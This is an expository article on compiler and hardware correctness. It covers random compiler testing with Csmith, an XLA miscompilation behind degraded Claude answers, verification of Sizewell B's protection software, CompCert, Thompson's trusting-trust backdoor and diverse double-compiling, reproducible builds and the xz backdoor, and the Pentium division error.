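The researchers then compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. If two compilers produced the same checksum and a third did not, the researchers suspected a bug in the third.

Majority voting relies on the compilers not sharing mistakes, and shared mistakes were the problem in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Yang and colleagues knew of that result and looked for the same problem, but never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer. They explained that most of the errors lie in optimizations, which work on an internal form of the program that differs from compiler to compiler. They conceded that their method would miss a mistake that every compiler made.

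#### What it found

Csmith exposed more than 325 previously unknown bugs in eleven compilers. Five were open-source, five were commercial, and the other was CompCert, much of which had been proved correct. Every compiler crashed on some valid input and silently miscompiled other valid input. Engineers routinely use some of the commercial compilers for safety-critical equipment, and each of these failed in both ways within a few hours of testing.

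GCC accounted for 79 of the bugs and LLVM for 202. About two-thirds of these made the compiler crash, which is a nuisance but at least a visible one. The other 95 produced wrong code. Here is a function that the GCC supplied with one release of Ubuntu Linux got wrong:

```c
int foo (void) {
  signed char x = 1;
  unsigned char y = 255;
  return x > y;
}
```

The function tests whether 1 is greater than 255. It should return 0, for "no", but the compiled version returned 1. The eight bits that represent 255 as an unsigned number represent −1 as a signed one, and 1 is greater than −1. Ubuntu's maintainers had heavily modified their copy of GCC, and the original version did not have this bug.

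The most common cause was a faulty safety check, the test that decides whether an optimization applies. For example, a compiler can shorten "*x* equals 5 or *x* is less than 10" to "*x* is less than 10", because 5 is less than 10. One version of LLVM applied this rule to "*x* equals 0 or *x* is less than −3" and dropped the first half. Its safety check compared 0 with −3 as unsigned 32-bit numbers, which turned −3 into 4,294,967,293. The resulting program gave the wrong answer whenever *x* was 0.

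Yang and colleagues gave several reasons to think that these bugs could affect programs written by people as well as those generated by Csmith. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which meant delaying a release until they were fixed. On at least eight occasions, an application developer independently ran into a wrong-code bug that the team had already reported. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimization switched off, the traditional way to avoid compiler bugs.

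Eight is small compared with 281, although it counts only reports that a compiler developer had explicitly marked as duplicates. Ordinary code probably rarely triggered most of these bugs. But C compilers also translate a huge amount of unusual code, such as operating-system internals and programs generated by other programs, and the researchers expected trouble there.

Researchers used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, to test ten versions of LLVM and eleven of GCC on a million programs. LLVM's miscompilation rate fell from about 2,000 per million in version 1.9 to 2 per million in version 2.8, and GCC's fell from 416 per million in version 3.0 to 54 in version 4.5. These figures probably make the later versions look more reliable than they were, because compiler developers had been fixing bugs that Csmith had found. Nobody can convert these rates for Csmith's programs into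 a rate for programs that people write.

### What developers and users did next

Developers of the open-source compilers fixed the bugs that researchers reported and asked for more reports. LLVM's team often fixed a bug within hours and usually within a week. *Random Testing of Open Source C Compilers* (Yang, 2014) reports that Chris Lattner, one of LLVM's creators, encouraged the researchers to submit reports and fixed many of the bugs himself. Commercial vendors were less welcoming, since the researchers were not paying customers and their findings could bring bad publicity. The researchers would therefore report a few errors to each vendor and move on.

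Users already worked around compiler bugs. Yang and colleagues quote Michael Wolfe, a compiler expert, as saying that software companies with complex programs usually had to turn off the optimizer for one or two files, whichever compiler they used. According to the website of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, most problems with building the library were due to the compiler. These programmers knew that compilers made mistakes, but kept using them because they could usually work around a mistake once they noticed it.

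The main response to Csmith was more testing of the same kind. Yang and colleagues estimated that each bug had cost them less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines. By 2014 Yang counted more than 450 bugs in GCC and LLVM alone. *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) introduced a way to test a compiler against itself. Le, Afshari and Su ran an existing program on a chosen input, noted which parts never executed, and deleted some of those parts at random. The shortened program must still give the same answer on that input, so any difference exposes a bug. In eleven months they found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, most of them miscompilations. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) reported more than 220 further bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler, found with a new generator that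 concentrated on code likely to trigger optimizations.

Programmers mainly wanted better tests. The source code of GCC and LLVM was already open to inspection, but this had not prevented the bugs. People read the code mainly after a failing test had narrowed down where to look. A smaller group wanted proof that compiled code is correct, especially where lives depend on it.

### A compiler fault in an AI system

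AI models depend on compilers too. A model computes its answer through an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which a specialized compiler arranges for the chip that will perform them. Researchers have applied Csmith's approach to these compilers. *NNSmith* (Liu et al., 2023) generated random models, compared the results from different systems, and found 72 new bugs.

Users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, encountered a compiler fault of this kind in August and September 2025. They had complained for weeks that its answers were getting worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers. The second, a configuration error on other servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a miscompilation by XLA, the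 compiler that prepares models for Google's TPU chips.

Claude writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one of the most likely. Anthropic used an approximate search to find those quickly. The compiled version of the search sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain models and certain numbers of requests handled together. Anthropic confirmed that this had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to two other models.

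In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model computed its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits, so two parts of the program could rank different tokens highest. In August 2025 the engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it, but it had also been hiding the bug in the approximate search.

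The fault was hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after the search, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic's usual evaluations of a model's abilities and conduct had not detected the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An ordinary program that picks the wrong number will probably print a wrong result, which somebody can compare with the right one, but a model that picks an unlikely word may still finish with a reasonable answer. If it does not, the user can't easily tell whether the cause is a compiler fault or a weakness of the model.

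Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one, accepting a small loss of speed, and worked with the XLA team on the compiler itself. It also promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

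## Checking compiled code without trusting the compiler

Most programmers can wait until they discover a miscompilation and then work around it, but safety regulators cannot, because a compiler's mistake in emergency equipment might first appear during an emergency. Some security researchers feared instead that someone would tamper with a compiler so that it put a backdoor in the programs it translated. Both groups looked for ways to check compiled code without assuming that the compiler was correct.

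### The reactor at Sizewell

In the early 1990s, Nuclear Electric was building Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast. A set of computers called the primary protection system would monitor measurements such as coolant temperature and shut the reactor down if one passed a safe limit. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes four redundant channels that voted on each action, and two votes were enough to trigger it. The source code was about 100,000 lines long, according to a report quoted in The Shape of Code's *Street cred has no place in guidelines for nuclear power stations* (2013).

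Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, notes that some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year, while regulators typically want fewer than one release of radioactivity in a million years. Protection against these faults may therefore fail no more than once in ten million demands. Welbourne wrote that the best anyone could justify for a single system was one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, so frequent faults need two different systems. Sizewell B had a secondary system that used no computers, but a minister's answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, indicates that it would cover only the more likely faults and that the reactor would depend on the software for the rarer ones.

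The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the British regulator, would not let Nuclear Electric run the software without an acceptable safety case, which is the full argument and evidence that a system is safe enough. It had seen the Canadian regulator demand much extra evidence for the Darlington plant when the software was almost finished. According to Welbourne, the British demands included reviews of documents and code, independent assessment, tracing of requirements to the program, tests with random sequences of plant conditions, and a demonstration that the machine code matched the source. The work took 250 person-years, or one person-year for every 400 lines of code.

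The reviewers read source code, but the reactor's processors would run machine code, which Nuclear Electric stored permanently in chips called PROMs (programmable read-only memory). If the compiler had made a mistake, the reactor would have run a different program from the one the reviewers approved. Pavey and Winsborrow (1993), in *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents*, named the translation tools as a potential source of errors and described a highly automated way to show that the code in the PROMs was equivalent to the source. A University of Southampton thesis, *The validation and verification of low-level code*, took the stricter view that nobody should rely on a compiler's output until someone has verified a real compiler.

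Current guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, now the British regulator, outlines how to make such a comparison. A tool disassembles the machine code, turning the bytes back into readable instructions. Analysts then translate the instructions into a form suitable for mathematical proof and show that they are equivalent to what the program should do. For the C line `y |= 255` from the previous section, they would show that the compiled instruction has the same effect as the line for every possible value of *y*, provided it writes to the location where the program keeps the last eight digits of *y*.

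The comparison is a proof about one program. It leaves the compiler a black box, since the analysts don't need to know why it chose particular instructions. They still have to trust their own tools and the processor, and they have to repeat the work whenever the program changes, but they can catch an error whatever its cause. The Office for Nuclear Regulation recommends the check for the most critical systems as a precaution against "erroneous or unwanted code", a phrase that covers both mistakes and sabotage.

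#### The public dispute

In January 1993 the British Computer Society sent the inspectorate an open letter about the protection software. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reported that the society thought it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a 100,000-line program. The society also found gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, which implied that errors might remain, and suggested upgrading the secondary system. Nuclear Electric's instrumentation manager replied that the safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. By the end of the month, according to Hansard (1993), the responsible minister had received six letters from MPs, and officials had answered about 300 pre-printed postcards.

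In March, according to Hansard, a minister told Parliament that the inspectorate was already addressing any safety issues it saw in the letter, and that Nuclear Electric planned no changes.

The PROM comparison could show only that the machine code matched the source, so it could not have settled the society's doubt that the program met its specification. The suggestion to upgrade the secondary system was reasonable, since Nuclear Electric's own defence rested partly on that system. An upgrade would have made the remaining errors less important without anyone having to find them. A press officer told Virus Bulletin (1993) during a site visit that every safety-critical feature had a backup and that the plant relied on no single system. That is more reassuring than the minister's 1989 description, in which the secondary system covered only some of the faults.

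An official study group later reported, in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), that nuclear protection software in Canada, France and Britain had tended to work satisfactorily, but that engineers had found it very hard to show in advance that it would. In Canadian reactors, every computer failure over 288 computer-years was safe, while about a quarter of failures in the conventional parts were potentially unsafe. The group still warned that operating records were far too short to show that any of these systems was free of design faults.

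British engineers have kept the approach. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering company Atkins would analyse the two new reactors' software with MALPAS, a set of tools that assessors had used at Sizewell B.

### Tracing machine code in aircraft

DO-178C, the 2011 version of the aviation software standard, grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. A companion document, DO-330, covers tool qualification, which means providing evidence that a tool can be relied on for a particular job.

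A developer has to qualify a tool only when using it to skip or reduce some other check. Most developers therefore never qualify their compiler. They test the compiled program against its requirements, and if it passes all the required checks, the authorities accept the compiler for that program. To leave a compiler's output unchecked in level A software, a developer would have to qualify the compiler at the strictest of five levels, which requires much the same kind of evidence as the flight software itself. A tool that can miss errors but not introduce them, such as one that measures test coverage, usually falls under the most lenient level.

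For level A software, an additional tracing rule requires the developer to find any machine code that does not correspond directly to a source statement and verify it separately. For example, a compiler might add a check that an array index is in range, or call a hidden routine to divide large numbers.

The rule is needed because tests that execute all of the source can miss part of the machine code. *Object Code Verification*, a paper from LDRA, which sells testing tools, gives the example of a short C function with a loop that runs while one variable is below 1 or another is above 1. A single call with the values 0 and 3 executes every line of the source. But a compiler may rearrange the loop so that the machine code tests the condition once before entering the loop and again at the end of each iteration. The machine code then contains a jump that skips the loop if the first test fails,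 and the call with 0 and 3 does not take that jump.

Developers commonly satisfy the tracing rule by compiling samples of every language construct they plan to use, with the compiler settings they will use for the real program, and reading the resulting instructions. This works best when the compiler translates each construct the same way every time, so some developers turn optimization off and accept a slower program. Of all the safety checks on compiled code, this one comes closest to requiring engineers to understand the compiler, but it only requires them to inspect its output. They learn which instructions the compiler produces for each construct they use without learning how it selects them.

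Some engineers would rather replace part of the testing with proof. *Using Formal Proof to meet Executable Object Code and Coverage Objectives in DO-333* describes FEVER, a project that aimed to prove code for unmanned vehicles down to the executable program. DO-333 is the aviation supplement on formal methods. The project used a mathematical model of the ARM 7 processor's instructions, based on work at Cambridge. In *Formal verification of machine-code programs*, Myreen, also at Cambridge, developed a way to translate machine code automatically into a form that is easier to reason about. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Myreen and Gerwin Klein used such methods to check the compiled code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose 9,500 lines of C already had a correctness proof. They compiled it with an ordinary version of GCC with some optimization on, which makes the compiled code much harder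 to compare with the C because the compiler has rearranged the program.

### CompCert

Another approach is to prove the compiler correct once, instead of checking each program it produces. Stepney's *Incremental Development of a High Integrity Compiler* describes an early industrial attempt for Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The team mathematically defined a small Pascal-like language and the processor's instructions, specified a translation for each construct, and set out to prove that the translation preserved meaning. The National Physical Laboratory then ran tests that regularly broke other compilers and found one bug, in 16-bit division, which was one of the few parts the team had not yet proved. The team fixed the routine and tested it on all 4.3 billion pairs of inputs.

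Programmers rewrote the mathematical specification by hand in the language Prolog to produce a working compiler, and their copying errors caused most of the problems during development. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria began in the 2000s, avoids most of that copying. Leroy wrote the main part of the compiler inside a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs. The proof assistant then automatically generated source code for the executable version.

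CompCert's central theorem is that if the compiler produces output for a C program whose behaviour the language defines, the output behaves in a way that the source program permits. CompCert translates the program through a series of intermediate languages. For each translation, Leroy proved that every step of the original program corresponds to steps in the translated one, and these proofs combine into one for the whole series. For some difficult jobs, such as deciding which values to keep in the processor's few built-in storage slots, CompCert uses an unproved method and then checks the answer with a proved checker, which is the Sizewell approach on a small scale.

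The theorem does not cover programs with undefined behaviour, and CompCert may reject a correct program without violating the theorem. The proof also does not cover the preprocessor, which prepares the source text, or the assembler and linker, which turn CompCert's instructions into an executable file. It assumes that Leroy's definitions of C and of the processor's instructions are accurate. Users also have to trust the proof assistant and the ordinary compiler that built their copy of CompCert.

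The Shape of Code objects that mathematical proofs cover only "bits" of CompCert, such as code generation. When Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with Csmith, they found several miscompilations in an early version, all in the unproved part that first processed the C source. Leroy then extended the proof to cover more of that part. They also found that CompCert could allocate 44,432 bytes of memory with a PowerPC instruction that needed the value −44,432 in a field whose minimum is −32,768. CompCert's definition of the PowerPC instructions omitted that limit, but the assembler checked it and rejected the code.

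Csmith found no miscompilations in the proved parts of CompCert. By early 2011 Yang and colleagues had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its latest version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find a wrong-code error. This is good evidence that the proof helped prevent such errors.

John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1 with a difficult new optimization turned on. He found no miscompilations by CompCert, none by Clang (LLVM's C compiler) with its optimizer off, and one by GCC with its optimizer off. By the 3/*p* rule, a million passes support a failure rate below about three in a million on programs of this kind, whichever compiler is tested. CompCert differs from the others in having a proof and in producing faster code than they do without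 optimization. Leroy replied that Csmith had been a great help with missing cases, in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. The theorem allows such stops, so only tests could find them.

Daniel Kästner and colleagues reported in 2018 that MTU Friedrichshafen, a German engine maker, had qualified CompCert for software that controls emergency diesel generators at nuclear power plants. Because the assembler and linker had not been proved correct, an additional tool compared the finished program with the instructions CompCert had generated. Airbus engineers worked with Leroy on using CompCert for flight-control software, where the usual practice of turning off optimization made programs slower.

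The people who proved CompCert correct had to understand the compiler, even though its users do not. Trying to prove a compiler correct can also expose mistakes before the proof is finished. Stepney reports that the weapons project's team found a flaw in the handling of function calls just by working out what they would have to prove.

### Ken Thompson's lecture

Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described a different threat in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He showed that a compiler can contain a backdoor that appears neither in its own source code nor in the source code of the programs it compiles.

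The trick works because most compilers are written in the language they compile, so an older copy of a compiler builds the next one. Thompson gave a harmless example. In C, the notation `\v` stands for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The first time programmers add this notation to a compiler, they have to write the number 11 in its source code. Once they have built that version, they can replace the 11 with `\v`, because the compiler now translates `\v` into 11. From then on the number appears nowhere in the source, but each copy of the compiler builds it into the next.

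A backdoor can be passed on in the same way. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that it recognizes the program that checks users' passwords and adds a second password known only to the attacker. Anyone reading the compiler's source could see this change, so the attacker also makes the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes whenever it compiles itself. After building this version once, the attacker restores the original source. Whenever someone uses the tampered compiler to build a new one from this clean source, the new compiler also contains both changes.

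Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had built such a compiler, and in 2023 the programmer Russ Cox published its code, which was only about a hundred lines long. Thompson's point was a serious problem for anyone who demanded inspection, because a reader could study every line of both programs and find nothing wrong.

CompCert has the same problem, because its users run a copy built by an ordinary compiler. A comparison like the one at Sizewell would expose the second password, unless the attacker had also tampered with the comparison tools. But such comparisons are too expensive for most software.

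### Diverse double-compiling

David Wheeler, an American security researcher, published a less laborious check called diverse double-compiling in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 doctoral dissertation. It uses a second compiler from a different origin to test whether a compiler's executable file corresponds to its source code. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler supposedly built itself, the check works as follows.

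1. The tester obtains the suspect compiler, A, and the source code from which its makers say they built it.
2. The tester compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, A1, contains different machine code from A, because T translates programs in its own way. But A1 should do the same job as A, since both come from the same source.
3. The tester uses A1 to compile the same source again. The result is A2.
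4. The tester compares A2 with A, byte by byte.

If A has not been tampered with, A2 should be identical to it. Two correct translations of the same compiler may differ internally, but they should produce the same output when they compile the same source code. If A contains a backdoor of Thompson's kind, A and A2 will differ, because the tester built A1 without using A and so the backdoor could not have been copied into A1 or A2.

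The method rests on several assumptions. T must not contain a backdoor that affects this compilation, though it may be slow and may contain other backdoors. It must also translate A's source correctly, which means the source cannot depend on behaviour the language leaves undefined. Compiler A must always produce the same output from the same input. The tester must also trust the computer that runs the procedure and the program that compares the files.

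These assumptions are weaker than they may appear. To defeat Wheeler's check, an attacker would have to put a matching backdoor in both compilers, or in something else the tester uses. Knight and Leveson had shown that independently written programs often share honest mistakes, but such mistakes would not be enough. The tester can also keep the choice of T secret and repeat the procedure with other compilers on other machines.

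Wheeler proved with the help of a theorem prover that, under his assumptions, a match means the executable corresponds to the source. He tried the method on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler that someone had deliberately corrupted, and it detected the corruption. The tester has to investigate a mismatch, because it may come from tampering or from a harmless difference such as leftover data in unused bytes.

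Even after a match, the compiler could contain a backdoor that its makers put in the source code, where a reader might miss it. Diverse double-compiling removes the need to trust the compiler's executable file, so reading the source for backdoors is worthwhile again.

### Reproducible builds and the xz backdoor

Most people download finished programs instead of building all their software from source. Anyone who controls the machine that builds a program can alter it without changing the published source. In 2020 investigators found that attackers had done this to SolarWinds, a company that sells network management software. About 18,000 customers had installed the altered version.

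A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions can produce exactly the same file. Independent people can then rebuild a program and compare their copy with the one the supplier distributes. Making a build reproducible is tedious because ordinary build tools introduce differences by recording the date, listing files in whatever order the disk returns them, or including the name of the build folder. Developers of Bitcoin and the Tor Browser, which users rely on to protect their money and privacy, adopted the practice early. Debian, a large volunteer-run version of Linux, began working on it in 2013.

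Reproducible builds can expose a tampered build machine, but not a tampered compiler that everyone uses, because every rebuild will produce the same bad file. Diverse double-compiling can expose such a compiler, but it requires reproducible builds, because otherwise the final comparison would fail over trivial differences.

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a widely used set of compression tools. Someone using the name Jia Tan, who had contributed to the project for more than two years and become a maintainer, had disguised the harmful code as test data. Jia Tan put the instruction that activated it only in the source archives that Linux distributions download, not in the public repository where developers read the code.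 The backdoor had reached test versions of several distributions, but few of the stable versions that most people use.

Rebuilding xz would not have revealed its backdoor, because an honest builder starting from the packaged archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. The incident drew attention to an earlier step, checking that the source distributions build matches the source people can read. Some distributions began taking source directly from public repositories. In 2025 the researcher Julien Malka proposed building xz from both the repository and the archive and comparing the results, which should be identical if nobody has tampered with the archive. Neither measure would stop a trusted maintainer from putting a backdoor in the repository.

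Work on reproducible builds continued in 2025. Malka, Stefano Zacchiroli and Théo Zimmermann rebuilt more than 700,000 packages from old versions of the Nix software collection and found that 69% to 91% were identical to the originals, with higher rates in later versions. Developers of Fedora, another version of Linux, proposed raising the share of reproducible packages from about 90% to 99%. Debian 13, released that August, included a tool for checking which installed packages others have reproduced. In July Google announced OSS Rebuild, a service that rebuilds popular packages from public collections for languages such as Python and JavaScript.

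Another group of developers has tried to avoid relying on any ready-made compiler. In 2023 GNU Guix, a system for building and installing software, began building its collection from a program of only 357 bytes. That program builds a slightly more capable one, and the process continues through simple assemblers and a small C compiler to a modern version of GCC. A patient reader can understand all 357 bytes by checking them against the processor's manual. But Guix still needed a much larger ready-made program to run the process, as well as an operating system and a processor, and no one person has read all of GCC's millions of lines of source code.

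## Floating-point hardware and the Pentium division error

Every method of checking compiled code assumes that the processor will execute it correctly. Floating-point hardware stores each number mainly as a significand, which holds the digits, and an exponent, which gives the position of the point. In decimal, 6.02 × 10²³ has the significand 6.02 and the exponent 23. Computers use powers of two instead, and the common 64-bit format gives the significand 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones.

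The hardware has to round any result that needs more digits than it can store. The binary expansions of numbers such as 4.1 and 1.1 never end, so the computer stores the nearest available values. Subtracting the stored 1.1 from the stored 4.1 gives 2.9999999999999996 instead of 3. The subtraction is correct, so the discrepancy comes from rounding the two inputs.

### Before a common standard

For many years different computers stored floating-point numbers in incompatible formats, as Shirriff (2024) recalls in *Intel's $475 million error*. They also rounded differently. The same program could give different answers on two companies' machines, and each company could say its hardware worked as designed.

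Users sometimes understood what the hardware did and objected to the design itself. IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964, originally kept no spare digit when they subtracted numbers in the longer of their two formats. A decimal machine that keeps three digits would have the same problem subtracting 0.999 from 1.00. Lining up the decimal points leaves no room for the last 9, so the machine subtracts 0.99 and gets 0.01 instead of 0.001. System/360 worked in base 16, so its result in such a case could be 16 times too large. After users complained, IBM added a spare digit, called a "guard digit", to the design in the late 1960s and altered the machines already installed.

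In 1985 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published a common standard for floating-point arithmetic, IEEE 754. According to Shirriff, it grew out of the 8087, an arithmetic chip that Intel had designed to work alongside its processors. Russinoff (1998) quotes the standard's central rule in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication*. The hardware must return the same value as if it had calculated the exact result and then rounded it. Once a program has chosen a way of rounding, each ordinary division has only one right answer. Testers therefore had a precise specification and could check one chip's answers against those of any correct chip.

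### How the Pentium divides

Intel's 486 processor used ordinary binary long division, which produces one binary digit of the answer per step. For the Pentium, released in 1993, Intel chose a method called SRT that produces two binary digits per step by working in base 4. The initials stand for Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who independently invented the method in the 1950s.

Long division in base 4 normally uses the digits 0 to 3. The Pentium uses −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so it can correct a digit that is slightly too high by making the next one negative. Shirriff illustrates this with a decimal division whose answer begins with 29. If the first digit is 3 instead of 2, the next can be −1, because 30 − 1 is 29.

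The chip first scales both numbers by powers of two, so that the divisor *d* lies between 1 and 2. It then repeats three operations, starting with the number it has to divide as the remainder *p*:

1. It looks up a digit *q* in a table, using the leading digits of *p* and *d*.
2. It subtracts *q* × *d* from *p*.
3. It multiplies what is left by 4, which gives the next remainder.

If *p* is the current remainder, *q* the chosen quotient digit and *d* the divisor, the next remainder is 4(*p* − *qd*). The remainder must stay between −8/3 and 8/3 of the divisor. Even if every remaining digit were 2, the largest allowed, they would add up to only 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + ... = 8/3, so no choice of digits can make up for a larger remainder. For some remainders, either of two neighbouring digits will work, but Edelman (1997) stresses in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* that the method never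 recovers from a digit that is not permitted.

The table takes seven binary digits of the remainder and four of the divisor, so it has 2,048 (2¹¹) entries. Many of them correspond to remainders that are too large to occur, and Intel's engineers filled these with 0. Five entries just inside the upper limit should have contained 2, but they also contained 0.

Carrying digits all the way along a long number is slow, so the chip stores the remainder as two numbers that add up to the true value. To choose a table entry, it adds only their leading digits. Each row of the table covers a range of 1/8, and this partial sum can point to a row one too low. The error is harmless if both that row and the correct one contain a suitable digit.

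#### A wrong division

Tim Coe, who designed floating-point hardware at Vitesse Semiconductor, found that the Pentium went badly wrong on 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. After scaling, the chip divides about 1.0003650 by 1.4999995. Edelman's rules for the table give these steps:

| Step | Remainder | Digit on a correct chip | Digit on a flawed Pentium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0004 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.9985 | −1 | −1 |
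| 3 | −1.9942 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.9766 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.9065 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.6259 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.5036 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | 3.9857 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.9427 | 2 | 0 |

At step 7 the chip could have used either 0 or −1. It read one row too low and used −1, which pushed the next remainder close to its limit of about 4. At step 8 it again read one row too low and found a valid 2. At step 9 it read the row above, where the 2 was missing.

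A correct chip now subtracts twice the divisor, multiplies by 4 and continues with 3.7709. The flawed chip subtracts nothing, so multiplying by 4 gives 15.7709. The circuit can only represent remainders from −8 up to 8, so the value wraps round to 15.7709 − 16, or −0.2291. The division then continues normally from this wrong remainder.

By step 10 the chip has multiplied the remainder by 4 nine times, so losing 16 there has the same effect as subtracting 256 from the original 4,195,835. The flawed Pentium in effect divides 4,195,579 by 3,145,727 and returns 1.33373907 instead of 1.33382045, an error in the fifth significant digit.

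Most divisions never come near a missing entry. Edelman proved that the chip can reach such an entry only from the one directly below it, and only if the divisor has six 1s in a row in the fifth to tenth binary places. Shirriff estimates that without a lucky side effect of other choices in the table, perhaps one random division in a thousand would have been wrong, instead of one in nine billion.

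### Two accounts of the cause

In a white paper published in November 1994, Intel said that engineers had calculated the table correctly, but that a script, or small program, had left out a few entries when transferring it to the circuit design.

Pratt had already suspected a mathematical mistake in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (1995). Shirriff found strong evidence for one by photographing the chip under a microscope, recording which transistors were present, and working out the table from them. The table was missing sixteen entries, not five, but divisions never reached the other eleven, so they caused no errors.

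The sixteen entries lie along the table's upper edge, as if someone had drawn that edge 1/8 too low. Because a lookup may use the row below the correct one, the designers had to lower some of the boundaries between digits by 1/8, so that both possible rows would contain a valid digit. But they should not have lowered the top edge, because a lookup may also use the correct row.

Shirriff's explanation fits the evidence better, since a copying error would be unlikely to remove exactly the entries that the mistake he describes would. He suspects that Intel's statement was technically true but misleading, because the "script" may have been the program that calculated the table. Robert Colwell, who helped design the later Pentium Pro, gave a third account. In his version, engineers shrank a table inherited from the 486 and relied on a faulty proof that the change was safe. Shirriff rejects this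 account because the 486 had no such table.

Which check would have found the error depends on its cause. Comparing the circuit with the intended table can catch a copying mistake but not an error in the intended table itself. The Pentium had a built-in test that read all 2,048 entries and combined them into a checksum. This test could detect manufacturing defects, but chips correctly manufactured with the wrong table passed it.

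Intel's engineers simplified the table when they repaired it. They put 2 in all the unused positions, not just the missing entries, so there was no longer a boundary that could be misplaced. The new circuit needed about a third fewer rows.

### How the error became public

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was using several PCs to study twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes the search. His program checked its work by recalculating published results and by adding up the reciprocals of the primes in two ways. On 13 June 1994 its count of primes differed from a published figure.

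Nicely spent the summer checking about 3,000 lines of code for mistakes and found that the Borland compiler was miscompiling some lines, which seemed to explain the trouble. But on 4 October the revised program gave different sums on a Pentium and a 486, and Nicely traced the difference to the reciprocal of 824,633,702,441.

Nicely again suspected the compiler first, but turning off its optimizations did not help. Over the next few weeks Nicely reproduced the error in another programming language, in a spreadsheet, and on a second Pentium with a different manufacturer's circuit board. Switching off the floating-point unit made the error disappear. A third Pentium, on display in an office supply shop, also made the error, but a 486 with the same type of internal connections as the Pentiums divided correctly. These comparisons were differential testing done by hand. Nicely located the fault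 in the chip more than four months after the first discrepancy.

Intel had already found the error in its own tests in May or June 1994, while engineers were working on the next processor. It corrected the design but did not tell customers. Nicely called Intel's technical support line on 24 October. Six days later he still had no useful answer, and he emailed about a dozen people and magazines to ask whether other Pentiums had the same problem. The message spread online, and *Electronic Engineering Times* published the story on 7 November. CNN reported it two weeks later.

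Intel at first offered replacements to customers who needed accurate division. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (Gwennap, 1994) reports that callers who said they did heavy floating-point work could get a new chip after leaving a $400 deposit, while staff tried to talk ordinary users out of a replacement. On 12 December IBM stopped selling computers with the Pentium. On 20 December Intel offered to exchange the chip for any owner concerned about the flaw (Intel, 1994). Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip* estimated the cost at $150 million to $800 million. In January Intel announced a $475 million charge for replacing and writing off the flawed processors.

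### 27,000 years or 24 days

Intel said that an average spreadsheet user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, but IBM said it could happen every 24 days. IBM Research (1994) set out the assumptions behind both figures.

Intel assumed that all digit patterns were equally likely, which gives one error in nine billion divisions, and that the user did 1,000 divisions a day. The expected wait for an error is therefore nine million days, or about 24,600 years, somewhat less than the published 27,000 years.

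IBM's researchers pointed out that people do not choose numbers at random. The most dangerous divisors are slightly less than 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or one of these multiplied or divided by a power of two. Ordinary decimal arithmetic can easily produce such numbers, as 4.1 − 1.1 does. IBM assumed that one divisor in 1,000 was dangerous and that one in 100,000 numbers divided by such a divisor would give an error, which works out to one error in 100 million divisions.

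IBM also assumed much heavier use. A 90 MHz Pentium might execute 75 million instructions a second, and if one in 16,000 is a division, it does about 4,690 divisions a second. Fifteen minutes of recalculation a day comes to 4.2 million divisions, and the user would encounter an error in 24 days.

Combining the two companies' assumptions shows which of them matters most:

| | 1,000 divisions a day (Intel) | 4.2 million divisions a day (IBM) |
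|---|---|---|
| One error in 9 billion (Intel) | about 24,600 years | just under 6 years |
| One error in 100 million (IBM) | about 270 years | 24 days |

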